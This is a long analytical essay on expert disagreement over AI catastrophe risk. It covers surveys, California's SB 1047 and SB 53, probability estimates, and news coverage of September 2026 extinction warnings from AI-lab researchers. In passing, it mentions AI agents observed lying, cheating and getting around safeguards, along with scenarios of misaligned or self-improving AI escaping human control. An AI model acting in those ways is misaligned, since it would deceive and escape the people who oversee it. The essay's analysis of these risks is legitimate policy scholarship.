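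The 18 figures also can't simply be combined. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. But Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated, because something like a race between companies could make several of them worse at once. They didn't ask the experts for the overall chance, so 85 per cent can't be attributed to them.

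### Learning or conformity

Saeri and colleagues set a demanding standard for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90 per cent of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 per cent had to match it exactly. The ratings met this standard in 81 per cent of cases where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable". The experts mostly agreed that users and the public are highly vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI bear most of the responsibility.

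They agreed much less about catastrophe. Their estimates of its probability varied widely, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as AI with the wrong goals. No single risk dominated their worries either. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, were among the top three risks for 26.8 per cent of them, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected if they had chosen at random.

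Experts' answers can converge without anyone having learned anything. Suppose nine experts put a risk at 5 per cent, and a tenth, who has seen worrying test results, says 40. If the tenth explains the results and the others raise their estimates, the group has learned. If the tenth instead sees a chart of the other nine answers and retreats to 10, the group agrees more closely but has lost information. Anonymity helps because nobody knows which answer came from a famous professor. But Saeri and colleagues showed participants charts of everyone's ratings along with the written reasons, so a lone dissenter could still see where the majority was.

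Dropout can also make experts appear to converge. Fifty-eight of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. If people with unusual views are more likely to leave, later answers will be closer together even if nobody changes their mind.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that their findings warrant "urgent, concrete action rather than further delay", and favour tools such as regulation and mandatory insurance. This goes further than either international report, and further than the survey alone can support. The experts rated the risks but were not asked which measures would work or what they would cost.

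### Could a conference forge a consensus?

Bommasani proposed in 2025 that NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference from which several of the surveys drew their samples, should be responsible for forming a consensus. He says a consensus must be legitimate, meaning that scientists can easily take part, and credible, meaning that it reflects the evidence and scientists reached it without coercion. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and he considers it the most prestigious meeting in the field.

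He suggests starting small, with a year-round working group, a special track for AI policy papers, and public debates with surveys before and after the conference. The first topics would be technical. One is which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on, since EU law already requires some developers to use tests "reflecting the state of the art" without specifying which tests qualify. Another is how to decide which models the rules should cover. US policy under President Biden used the computing power needed to train a model, but researchers disagree about whether this is a good guide to the model's danger.

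The obvious objection is that AI researchers are too divided. Bommasani has three answers:

- Climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached a consensus only through sustained effort, so division is no reason not to try.
- People who disagree about fundamentals can still find common ground. Those who worry about today's harms and those who worry about future ones may both want better ways of measuring what AI does.
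- Where the answer is unknown, researchers can agree on how to find it.

The comparison with climate science is the weakest of these answers. Climate scientists had physical theory and decades of measurements to help them agree, and discussion can't supply the equivalent for an event like extinction. The other two answers are stronger because they don't require anyone to give up a prediction. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates to 8 May 2025, has a similar aim. As its title indicates, it concerns what researchers should study, and people can agree on that while giving very different odds of disaster.

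NeurIPS would bring its own problems. Bommasani acknowledges that it depends heavily on AI industry funding and that company staff help lead it. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, as they do in paper review. Those rules may work less well for policy, because a reviewer can step aside from one paper, but a regulation on computing power affects every large AI company at once. The conference also brings together people who build AI. They are the right people to ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to, but other researchers know more about how AI affects workers or children.

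Bommasani also warns that parallel attempts to form consensus could split the field, whereas parallel research is usually helpful. A lawmaker facing three rival statements might well ignore all of them. But if separate groups with different members reached the same conclusion, that would be better evidence than agreement within one group. The present bodies offer little of this benefit because their members overlap. At least six of the Safety Report's writers also co-wrote the Delphi study, and Bommasani himself helped write both editions of the Safety Report, which he calls the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy.

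## California's SB 1047 and whether law should wait for agreement

In 2024 California's legislators voted on an AI safety bill while some of the world's best-known AI researchers gave them opposite advice. Senate Bill 1047, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, would have required developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train to publish a safety plan, test the models for severe risks and be able to shut them down. If such a model helped cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage, for example through a cyberattack on a power grid, its developer could have been liable if it had not taken reasonable care.

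Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower law followed a year later. People still disagree about how much evidence or agreement a government needs before it acts.

### Letters from both sides

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (7 August 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The four professors conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but wrote that, "as some of the experts who understand these systems most", they were confident that the risks justified safety testing.

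A larger group of academics soon joined them in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The academics had differing views about the bill and the risks, but all wanted Newsom to sign it. They included Bart Selman, who had co-chaired AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former staff of leading AI companies also supported the bill. OpenAI, where some of them worked, opposed it.

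The opponents included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom the press calls the "godmother of AI". In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, Li (2024) predicted that the bill would punish developers for misuse they couldn't foresee, and that its "kill switch" would devastate open-source software and university research. She was largely wrong about the switch. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had already explained in June that developers would only need to be able to shut down copies they controlled, so a student's downloaded model would have been safe.

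Andrew Ng argued in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. The maker of an electric motor can't guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb, he argued, so it makes more sense to regulate what people build with motors, such as blenders and bombs. This approach works well when a company turns the technology into a product for the public. But Russell and colleagues asked what the "application" is when a criminal uses a model directly to attack a power grid. The only parties left to regulate are the criminal, who will ignore the law, and the model's developer.

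According to VentureBeat, Yann LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" because of inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps in AI would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". This was boundary work, and the charge of inexperience is odd because the supporters included Hinton. AI has also advanced faster since then than most forecasters expected.

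Researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement against the bill too. They called its benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical", according to CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill. Berkeley researchers signed letters on both sides.

Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about liability, open software and the economy. Winning a Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, doesn't make someone an authority on those subjects. Two researchers who gave the same odds of disaster could still have disagreed about the bill.

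### How politicians cited the experts

In its June analysis, the Assembly committee quoted the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the 22-word statement on extinction, listed famous signatories, and concluded that the need to respond was "evident". But the statement on extinction had proposed no policy. The signatories the committee named included Sam Altman, whose company later opposed the bill, and Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

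Wiener's staff relied on a survey and a citation ranking. In their press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, they pointed out that the two most-cited AI researchers of all time, Hinton and Bengio, supported the bill. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, opposed it, so citing that year's winners instead would have shown a two-to-one split.

They also cited "a recent survey" in which 70 per cent of AI researchers wanted society to prioritise safety research more. They didn't name the survey, but the figure matches AI Impacts' 2023 result. That survey did not ask about SB 1047, so the figure does not measure support for the bill. Ng, who called the bill "a grave mistake", also wanted more research into harms that nobody has yet identified, so he could have been among the 70 per cent.

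Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), supported the bill in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* by citing "a consensus paper from twenty-five leading scientists" on extreme risks. They used the word "consensus" loosely, since the paper's 25 authors presumably agreed with what they wrote, but that doesn't show that other experts did.

Opponents of the bill cited disagreement among researchers. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, Democratic members of Congress from California, called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said researchers disagreed about the field's scope, categories and definitions (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They concluded that there was no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law. That doesn't follow, because researchers can disagree about how to classify dangers and still have good evidence that some are real. They also cited a paper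 that had challenged claims of "emergent", or suddenly appearing, abilities in language models. If abilities grow smoothly, dangerous ones should be easier to foresee, which would make a law based on testing more practical.

Lofgren had made a better argument in an earlier letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. She wrote that companies could not be sure they were complying with the law because there were not yet standard tests for whether a model could cause a "critical harm". Russell and colleagues replied that leading companies had already promised, at a summit in Seoul, to set limits on risk and check whether their models exceeded them. It does seem odd for a company to promise this voluntarily and then call it impossible as a legal duty. But vagueness matters more in a law than in a promise, because a company that breaks the law can lose a great deal of money rather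 than just some goodwill.

### What Newsom asked for

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) wrote that any law that applied only in California "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The Assembly committee later read the veto as a response to the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late.

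He did not ask for agreement among experts. Evidence and agreement are different requirements. One good experiment can provide evidence before most researchers accept its result, and doctors agreed for decades on a mistaken theory of stomach ulcers.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His first point had some support from *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), published five days earlier, which found no solid evidence for the computing-power thresholds in American and European policy. The Assembly committee had also admitted that models above the bill's threshold might prove "completely harmless", and wanted a new state body to be able to revise the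 threshold from 2027. But Newsom gave no evidence that smaller models are dangerous, and if they are, that is a reason for a broader law.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener said it was absurd to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, because "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had helped craft it. But Newsom had asked about evidence, and famous supporters are not evidence. Wiener could have argued that the bill would help produce evidence by making companies test their models and publish their safety plans.

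### The narrower law

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he was working with Li and other researchers on a "science-based" analysis of the most advanced models (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). This effort became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In June 2025 the group recommended more disclosure by AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, without endorsing any particular bill.

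Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) summarises its main duties. The law also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. SB 53 kept most of the first bill's rules on information and dropped most of its direct controls:

| Measure | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
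|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster for researchers | Yes | Planning only |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Compulsory outside audits | Yes | No |

The two sides had agreed on much of this before the veto, and the working group later made that agreement official. Lofgren and Eshoo opposed SB 1047 but liked its whistleblower protections and public reporting. Li and Narayanan co-wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* with 15 others. The paper called for more transparency and for reports of harm after a model's release. They also expected "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" in the near future, much as the bill's supporters did.

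The votes are a poor measure of how much support grew. The state Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0, but it had also passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 to 1. It passed the final version of SB 1047 by only 29 to 9.

People who disagree about the danger can agree on a reporting rule because it can be worth its cost even if the danger is small. Suppose a disaster would cost $500 million. A testing programme that costs $10 million and halves the chance of disaster is worth the money if that chance is above 10 ÷ (0.5 × 500), or 4 per cent. A reporting rule that costs $100,000 and cuts the chance by a tenth is worth the money if the chance is above 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 500), or 0.2 per cent. An expert who puts the chance at 10 per cent will therefore want both measures, while one who puts it at 1 per cent will want only the reporting rule.

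Other mild proposals attracted broad support. In 2025 Hinton, Bengio and colleagues endorsed SB 813, a bill for voluntary AI testing, in a letter also signed by Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that less far-reaching proposals were winning over opponents of the 2024 bill. Voluntary rules place little burden on anyone who doubts the danger, so this support does not show that the doubters had changed their minds.

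### Probabilities that nobody can check

The same calculation breaks down for extinction. The loss is so large that even a tiny probability of it could justify almost any action. The result then depends entirely on that probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor made this case in a 2024 essay called *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, and an astronomer can use physics to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases to count and no equivalent theory, so they rely on personal judgement, which looks like a measurement when expressed as a percentage. Evidence from surveys and forecasting projects supports the argument. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, two groups argued for eight weeks and still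 ended with median estimates of 20 and 0.12 per cent.

But a government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to use a number. A governor who vetoes a bill because its costs outweigh its benefits has implicitly decided that the danger is not large enough to justify those costs. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, and SB 53 fits that approach well. The approach helps less with deciding on a ban or a pause, which may be essential if the risk is 20 per cent and very wasteful if it is 0.12 per cent.

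Their objection also applies less to SB 1047 than to some of the arguments for it. The bill concerned mass casualties and damage above $500 million, and nobody would have needed to estimate the chance of extinction to apply it. Developers would still have had to judge whether a risk was "unreasonable", though, without an agreed way to do so.

### Evidence first

Bommasani and colleagues wanted stronger laws to require stronger evidence, with a "high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy". They proposed that researchers and policymakers draw up a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a model with a particular dangerous ability, to suitable responses. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help terrorists build a weapon could still agree on what to do if a test showed that it could.

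This is a sensible way to make progress without consensus, but it requires tests that detect the ability in time. It also leaves open which policies are "highly committal". *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), an article that Wiener's office helped to arrange, called SB 1047 a "light touch", while Li called it "overly and arbitrarily restrictive". A light bill would need only modest evidence and a restrictive one a great deal, so people who accepted the same rule could still disagree about whether SB 1047 met it.

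Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that demanding strong evidence before regulating can be a way to stall, as it was for tobacco companies. Casper and Hadfield-Menell had signed the academics' letter for SB 1047. Their strongest argument is that AI companies know the most about their own models and largely decide what to test and publish. If lawmakers won't require disclosure until they have seen strong evidence of danger, they may never see it, however dangerous the models are. Casper and colleagues therefore want early laws that make companies produce and share evidence.

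Their argument supports disclosure rules much better than it supports liability or a ban. We also can't use it to determine which calls for evidence are sincere, or when there is enough evidence. A company may ask for more research because it wants to delay a law, and the research may still be necessary.

### Science at the speed of AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried about AI, was more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than most people who share her concern. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumours even when they contain some information, because admitting them would lead to worse mistakes. Science has similarly strict standards, which make it slow. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide released by human activity, about eighty years before anything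 like a scientific consensus emerged.

Cotra does not want to relax these standards. She thinks that if policymakers relied less on science, they would probably adopt vaccine bans and other destructive policies, not careful AI regulation. But she thinks the standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. METR found in a randomised trial that early 2025 AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tried to study the tools of late 2025, some participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI.

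She still thinks there is "a shot" at a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards. Researchers used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents or let them run unsupervised on the internet. People have now done both, and researchers have seen thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. AI is also progressing fast enough to produce new evidence every few months, whereas climate scientists waited decades for some of theirs.

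A reader asked how large this "shot" was. METR's experience is a reason for doubt, since the tools changed before the researchers could repeat their study. Even if researchers agreed on every case of cheating by today's agents, they could still disagree about what much more capable agents would do and whether cheating will lead to catastrophe. Cotra's hope is more convincing for standards on testing and security, because those can be based on behaviour that researchers have already observed.

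We remember Arrhenius because he was right about warming, and have forgotten many people whose speculations were wrong. His case shows that science can be slow to accept a true idea, but we can't use it to tell which of today's speculative ideas are true.

### Disagreement as a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the lack of consensus as a reason for alarm. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that experts in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about how a machine works. Immaturity usually makes a technology safer, they say. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, because a bomb requires detailed understanding. But AI companies "grow" their systems through training without understanding their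 inner workings, so they can make AI more powerful before the arguments are settled.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks expert disagreement means there is nothing to worry about. If engineers were setting off ever larger explosions without knowing why they worked, disagreement among experts about the danger would not be reassuring.

Their comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker. They write that virtually all of its scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe. But that is a claim about what would happen if countries fought such a war. The closest claim about AI is that a hostile superintelligence would be dangerous, and most sceptics would surely agree with that while doubting that anyone will build one or that it would be hostile. Experts in mature fields disagree about forecasts too. Seismologists understand earthquakes well but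 still can't say when the next large one will come.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that disagreement doesn't prove their thesis, and tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves. Experts in an immature field could be badly wrong in either direction. Whether that justifies stopping development depends on who has to prove their case. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence would require developers to prove theirs, whereas opponents of SB 1047 wanted regulators to prove theirs first.

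### Waiting for an accident

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that experts agree "governance is failing". The survey asked American foreign policy specialists, not AI researchers, about the world in 2035. More than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented, which is not quite the same as failing. Only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. More than 70 per cent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change, although Newsom had written that California should not wait for one.

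Forty-six per cent of the respondents expected only a few organisations or countries to be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 per cent expected dozens. The council suggests that the second group expects such models to become smaller and cheaper. If that happens, a law like SB 1047 that covers only models costing more than $100 million to train could miss many of the dangerous ones, as Newsom feared.

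## The September 2026 warnings and how the news reported them

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a thread on X that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...". This was a claim of consensus among insiders, made without a survey, a list of signatures or a report. The thread drew 142 million views within about 36 hours, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

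### From a resignation to the White House

Coxon had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. In a TIME interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. His thread accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, but not fake.

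Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's post about what AI's builders believe. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He added, as NDTV reported, that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

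The next day Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that 10 per cent was not an unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction, and politicians from both American parties responded. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wanted Anthropic to delay its stock market listing until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

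Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that month, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. By 15 September the Singaporean broadcaster CNA had published an explainer, *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), in which one expert thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

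### What evidence there was for Coxon's sentence

Coxon gave no numbers. "The people building AI" might mean all of them, most of them or many of them, and "could" fits any chance above zero. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 0.3 per cent chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2030, and someone with that estimate might still agree that AI "could" kill everyone by then. Read this way, Coxon's sentence is nearly impossible to refute. Most readers probably took it as the much stronger claim that most builders see a substantial chance of extinction within about four years.

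His own evidence was three years of working with these people. He told TIME that he had discussed his decision with "many" colleagues before leaving and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks. This is a weaker claim than the one he posted. In the same interview, he said that OpenAI had many more people than Anthropic who were there for the money or hadn't really thought about the stakes, so he can't have meant that all of AI's builders share the fear.

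More evidence came from the people who replied. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the posts of nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher. They did not all make the same claim, or speak for the same group:

| Person | Employer | Whose belief | What they wrote about the danger |
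|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic | "The people building AI" | Could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | "We" | Could kill all humans; his own estimate is over 10% within ten years |
| Samuel Marks | Anthropic | "AI developers" | Could cause extinction or similarly bad outcomes, perhaps in the next few years |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic | "My peers" | No viable scientific plan yet for the risks of self-improving AI |
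| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind | "Many researchers" | They may be building something that could kill everyone |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | His own | Doesn't know the odds of literal extinction, but sees many ways for AI to go badly |

Only Coxon gave the end of the decade as a date, and only Hubinger gave a probability.

These replies can't show how common the belief is, because people chose whether to post. Anthropic had about 5,600 staff in July, by the LinkedIn count that Andrew Trask used for the employees' open letter. If only 2 per cent of them shared Coxon's fear, that would be more than 100 people, far more than wrote the supportive posts Zeteo collected. A dozen such posts would be unsurprising whether 2 per cent or 80 per cent of the staff agreed. Several of the people who replied also work on safety, and companies hire safety researchers partly because those researchers take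 the danger seriously.

Some commentators also counted silence as agreement. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, stressed that "nobody at Anthropic denied it". But a researcher who thought the risk was tiny had little to gain from publicly contradicting the head of alignment science, and a company about to sell shares has many reasons to say little. Anthropic's spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", and stressed the strength of its safeguards. Fortune was more careful, reporting that two current employees had confirmed *some* of Coxon's assertions.

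Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", a claim that could be checked. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. But that survey covered researchers who publish papers, and Marks was writing about company staff, so both could be right. The Axios reporters offered some support, having talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked". But they also told readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

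All this is good evidence that fear of extinction is common among safety researchers at Anthropic, and fair evidence that it extends to people who build the models, as Coxon did. It is poor evidence that most of the industry's technical staff expect the danger before 2031. An anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies, with a published response rate, would largely settle how common these views are.

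Even the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a harsh critic, accepted the more modest version. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that Coxon was in a position to describe "common (presumably not universal)" thinking at OpenAI and Anthropic. Marcus thinks this view is mistaken, and he knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. In his view, people at these companies have technical expertise but no special knowledge of how the wider world works, or of how a war between humans and machines would go. He complains that the media too rarely separate what Coxon can speak to from what lies outside his expertise. The complaint is fair, because Coxon's account of what his colleagues think could be accurate even if they are wrong about AI.

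### Were they selling something?

Other critics doubted that the fear was sincere, or at least that it was free of ulterior motives. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic", and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have become his, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is decent evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about colleagues who stayed and kept their shares. One of them, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, but nobody can test that promise. The marketing theory also fits poorly with the fact that the warning gave a presidential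 adviser a reason to demand a halt to Anthropic's share sale.

Marcus argues that such warnings bring the companies more investment, which could be true even if every researcher who voices them is honest.

### How ten years became four

By 10 September Hubinger's reply had 40 million views, against 24 million for the post it endorsed, so many people met Coxon's claim with a number already attached. The number and the dates then changed as journalists retold them:

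- Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, moved Coxon's deadline from the end of this decade to about 2036, inside quotation marks.
- The Washington Times (2026) reported Marks as saying that developers believe AI could cause extinction "in the next few years". Marks had written one sentence about what developers believe, which included "similarly bad outcomes", and a separate one about how soon it could happen.
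- Axios combined "by the end of the decade", "within the next decade" and "the next few years" into a single warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade".
- Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, has a plural in the headline for a phrase that one man wrote.

In the clearest case, Shendruk (2026), a critic of such numbers, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, but a few lines later describes the claim as a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030".

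If the risk is the same every year, moving the deadline to 2030 without changing the number more than doubles the yearly risk. A 10 per cent chance over ten years leaves a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten. The chance of surviving the first four is 0.9 to the power of 0.4, or about 96 per cent, so the risk over four years is about 4 per cent. Hubinger's own estimate for 2030 would depend on when he expects self-improving AI to arrive, which his post doesn't say. The exaggeration may have been unintentional, since "decade" can mean either the next ten years or the 2020s.

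Some reports weakened the claim. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon warned that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade, which does not necessarily mean extinction. The headline of Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, limits the claim to "some researchers", but the summary attributes the fear to "people in the artificial intelligence industry". Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* kept Hubinger's ten-year timeframe and made clear that he was one researcher.

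News reports can change a warning's predicted outcome as well as its date. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) cites Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined the board of its foundation. Christiano wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" that people would soon and irreversibly lose control of AI, and that if this happened "most people could die". The title refers to human extinction, which is a worse outcome than the one he described.

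### A hunch with a percent sign

The week also brought p(doom) into mainstream news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, that Musk had put it as high as 20 per cent, and that Amodei saw a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure covers more outcomes than the other two, because things could go really badly without everyone dying. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and then lists Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent.

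An expert's estimate can vary greatly with the definition of doom. In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 20 per cent and the chance of some sort of catastrophe at about 70 per cent. A journalist could honestly report either figure as his estimate of doom.

Even one person's estimates for roughly the same event can vary. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a campaign page from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Hinton as saying in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was "more than 50 percent". The page presents this as his personal estimate, so the 10 to 20 per cent that newspapers quote as his opinion may already take into account the views of people who disagree with him.

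Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argued, forecasters of extinction have no past cases to go on. On this view, averaging many hunches doesn't help because it only combines many baseless numbers into one. Shendruk also thinks the numbers distract people from harms happening now, such as the more than 1,600 cases in the AI Incident Database.

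Much of this is right. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a hunch and useless for calculating an insurance premium, but it does show that the person in charge of alignment science at a leading company is seriously worried. Shendruk's own table of p(doom) figures also gives a lopsided picture of opinion. Its five names range from Altman, at "above zero", to Eliezer Yudkowsky, at over 95 per cent, and include no prominent sceptic such as Yann LeCun.

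Axios explained that people inside AI companies can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders hear it as a safety engineer's estimate, like a one-in-ten chance of a plane crashing, which no passenger would accept.

Geoffrey Irving is a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME on 3 October, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. Irving was "not claiming precision", and gave the figure to highlight that several fundamental debates about AI remain unresolved. Irving argues that they will stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so people should pause AI development now. TIME's one-line description of the essay includes the 50 per cent figure but not the caveat.

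The caveat is important because ignorance does not by itself imply a 50 per cent risk. Irving names three things that affect our survival: what AI can do, what it is motivated to do, and how people act. Suppose we know nothing about any of them and give each an even chance of going badly, independently of the others. If all three must go badly for everyone to die, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If any one of them is enough, it is 87.5 per cent. Choosing between these figures requires an argument about how disaster would happen. Irving offers one in the essay, and readers should judge the 50 per cent estimate by that argument.

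Irving's case for acting early doesn't depend on the number, but an unresolved dispute isn't by itself a reason for a government to choose a pause over, say, compulsory testing.

### Nine who agree and three who don't

Zeteo ran the headline "9 AI Experts Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon". One of the nine was Wolfe, who had written that he didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction. The larger problem is that the list's editors looked only for alarmed people, so all nine would agree whatever the rest of the field thought.

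A year earlier, a different format had produced a different answer. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), five experts answered that question for The Conversation, and three of them said no. This format lets readers see that experts disagree, but five people are too few to represent a field, even if they are picked at random. If only 30 per cent of all experts would say no, a random group of five would still include three or more of them about one time in six.

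Journalists usually worry about false balance, giving two sides equal weight when expert opinion is lopsided. On AI and extinction, the right balance is hard to judge. About half of the researchers who answered two of AI Impacts' questions in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similar disaster, and the rest gave less. An article that quoted one researcher from each half would summarize that survey reasonably well.

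Much of the September coverage had the opposite fault, false unanimity. The Next Web's article, one of the fuller accounts of the week, names eight researchers, including Coxon, who were alarmed in some form. Six of the eight work or have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. The article quotes only one researcher on the other side, Marcus, in two sentences near the middle. Its headline sets "AI researchers" against "the Pentagon", so a hurried reader could conclude that the scientists agree and only the military objects. But the article was about reactions to a viral thread, and the people reacting were alarmed colleagues. One article can't show whether false unanimity is more common than false balance in AI news as a whole.

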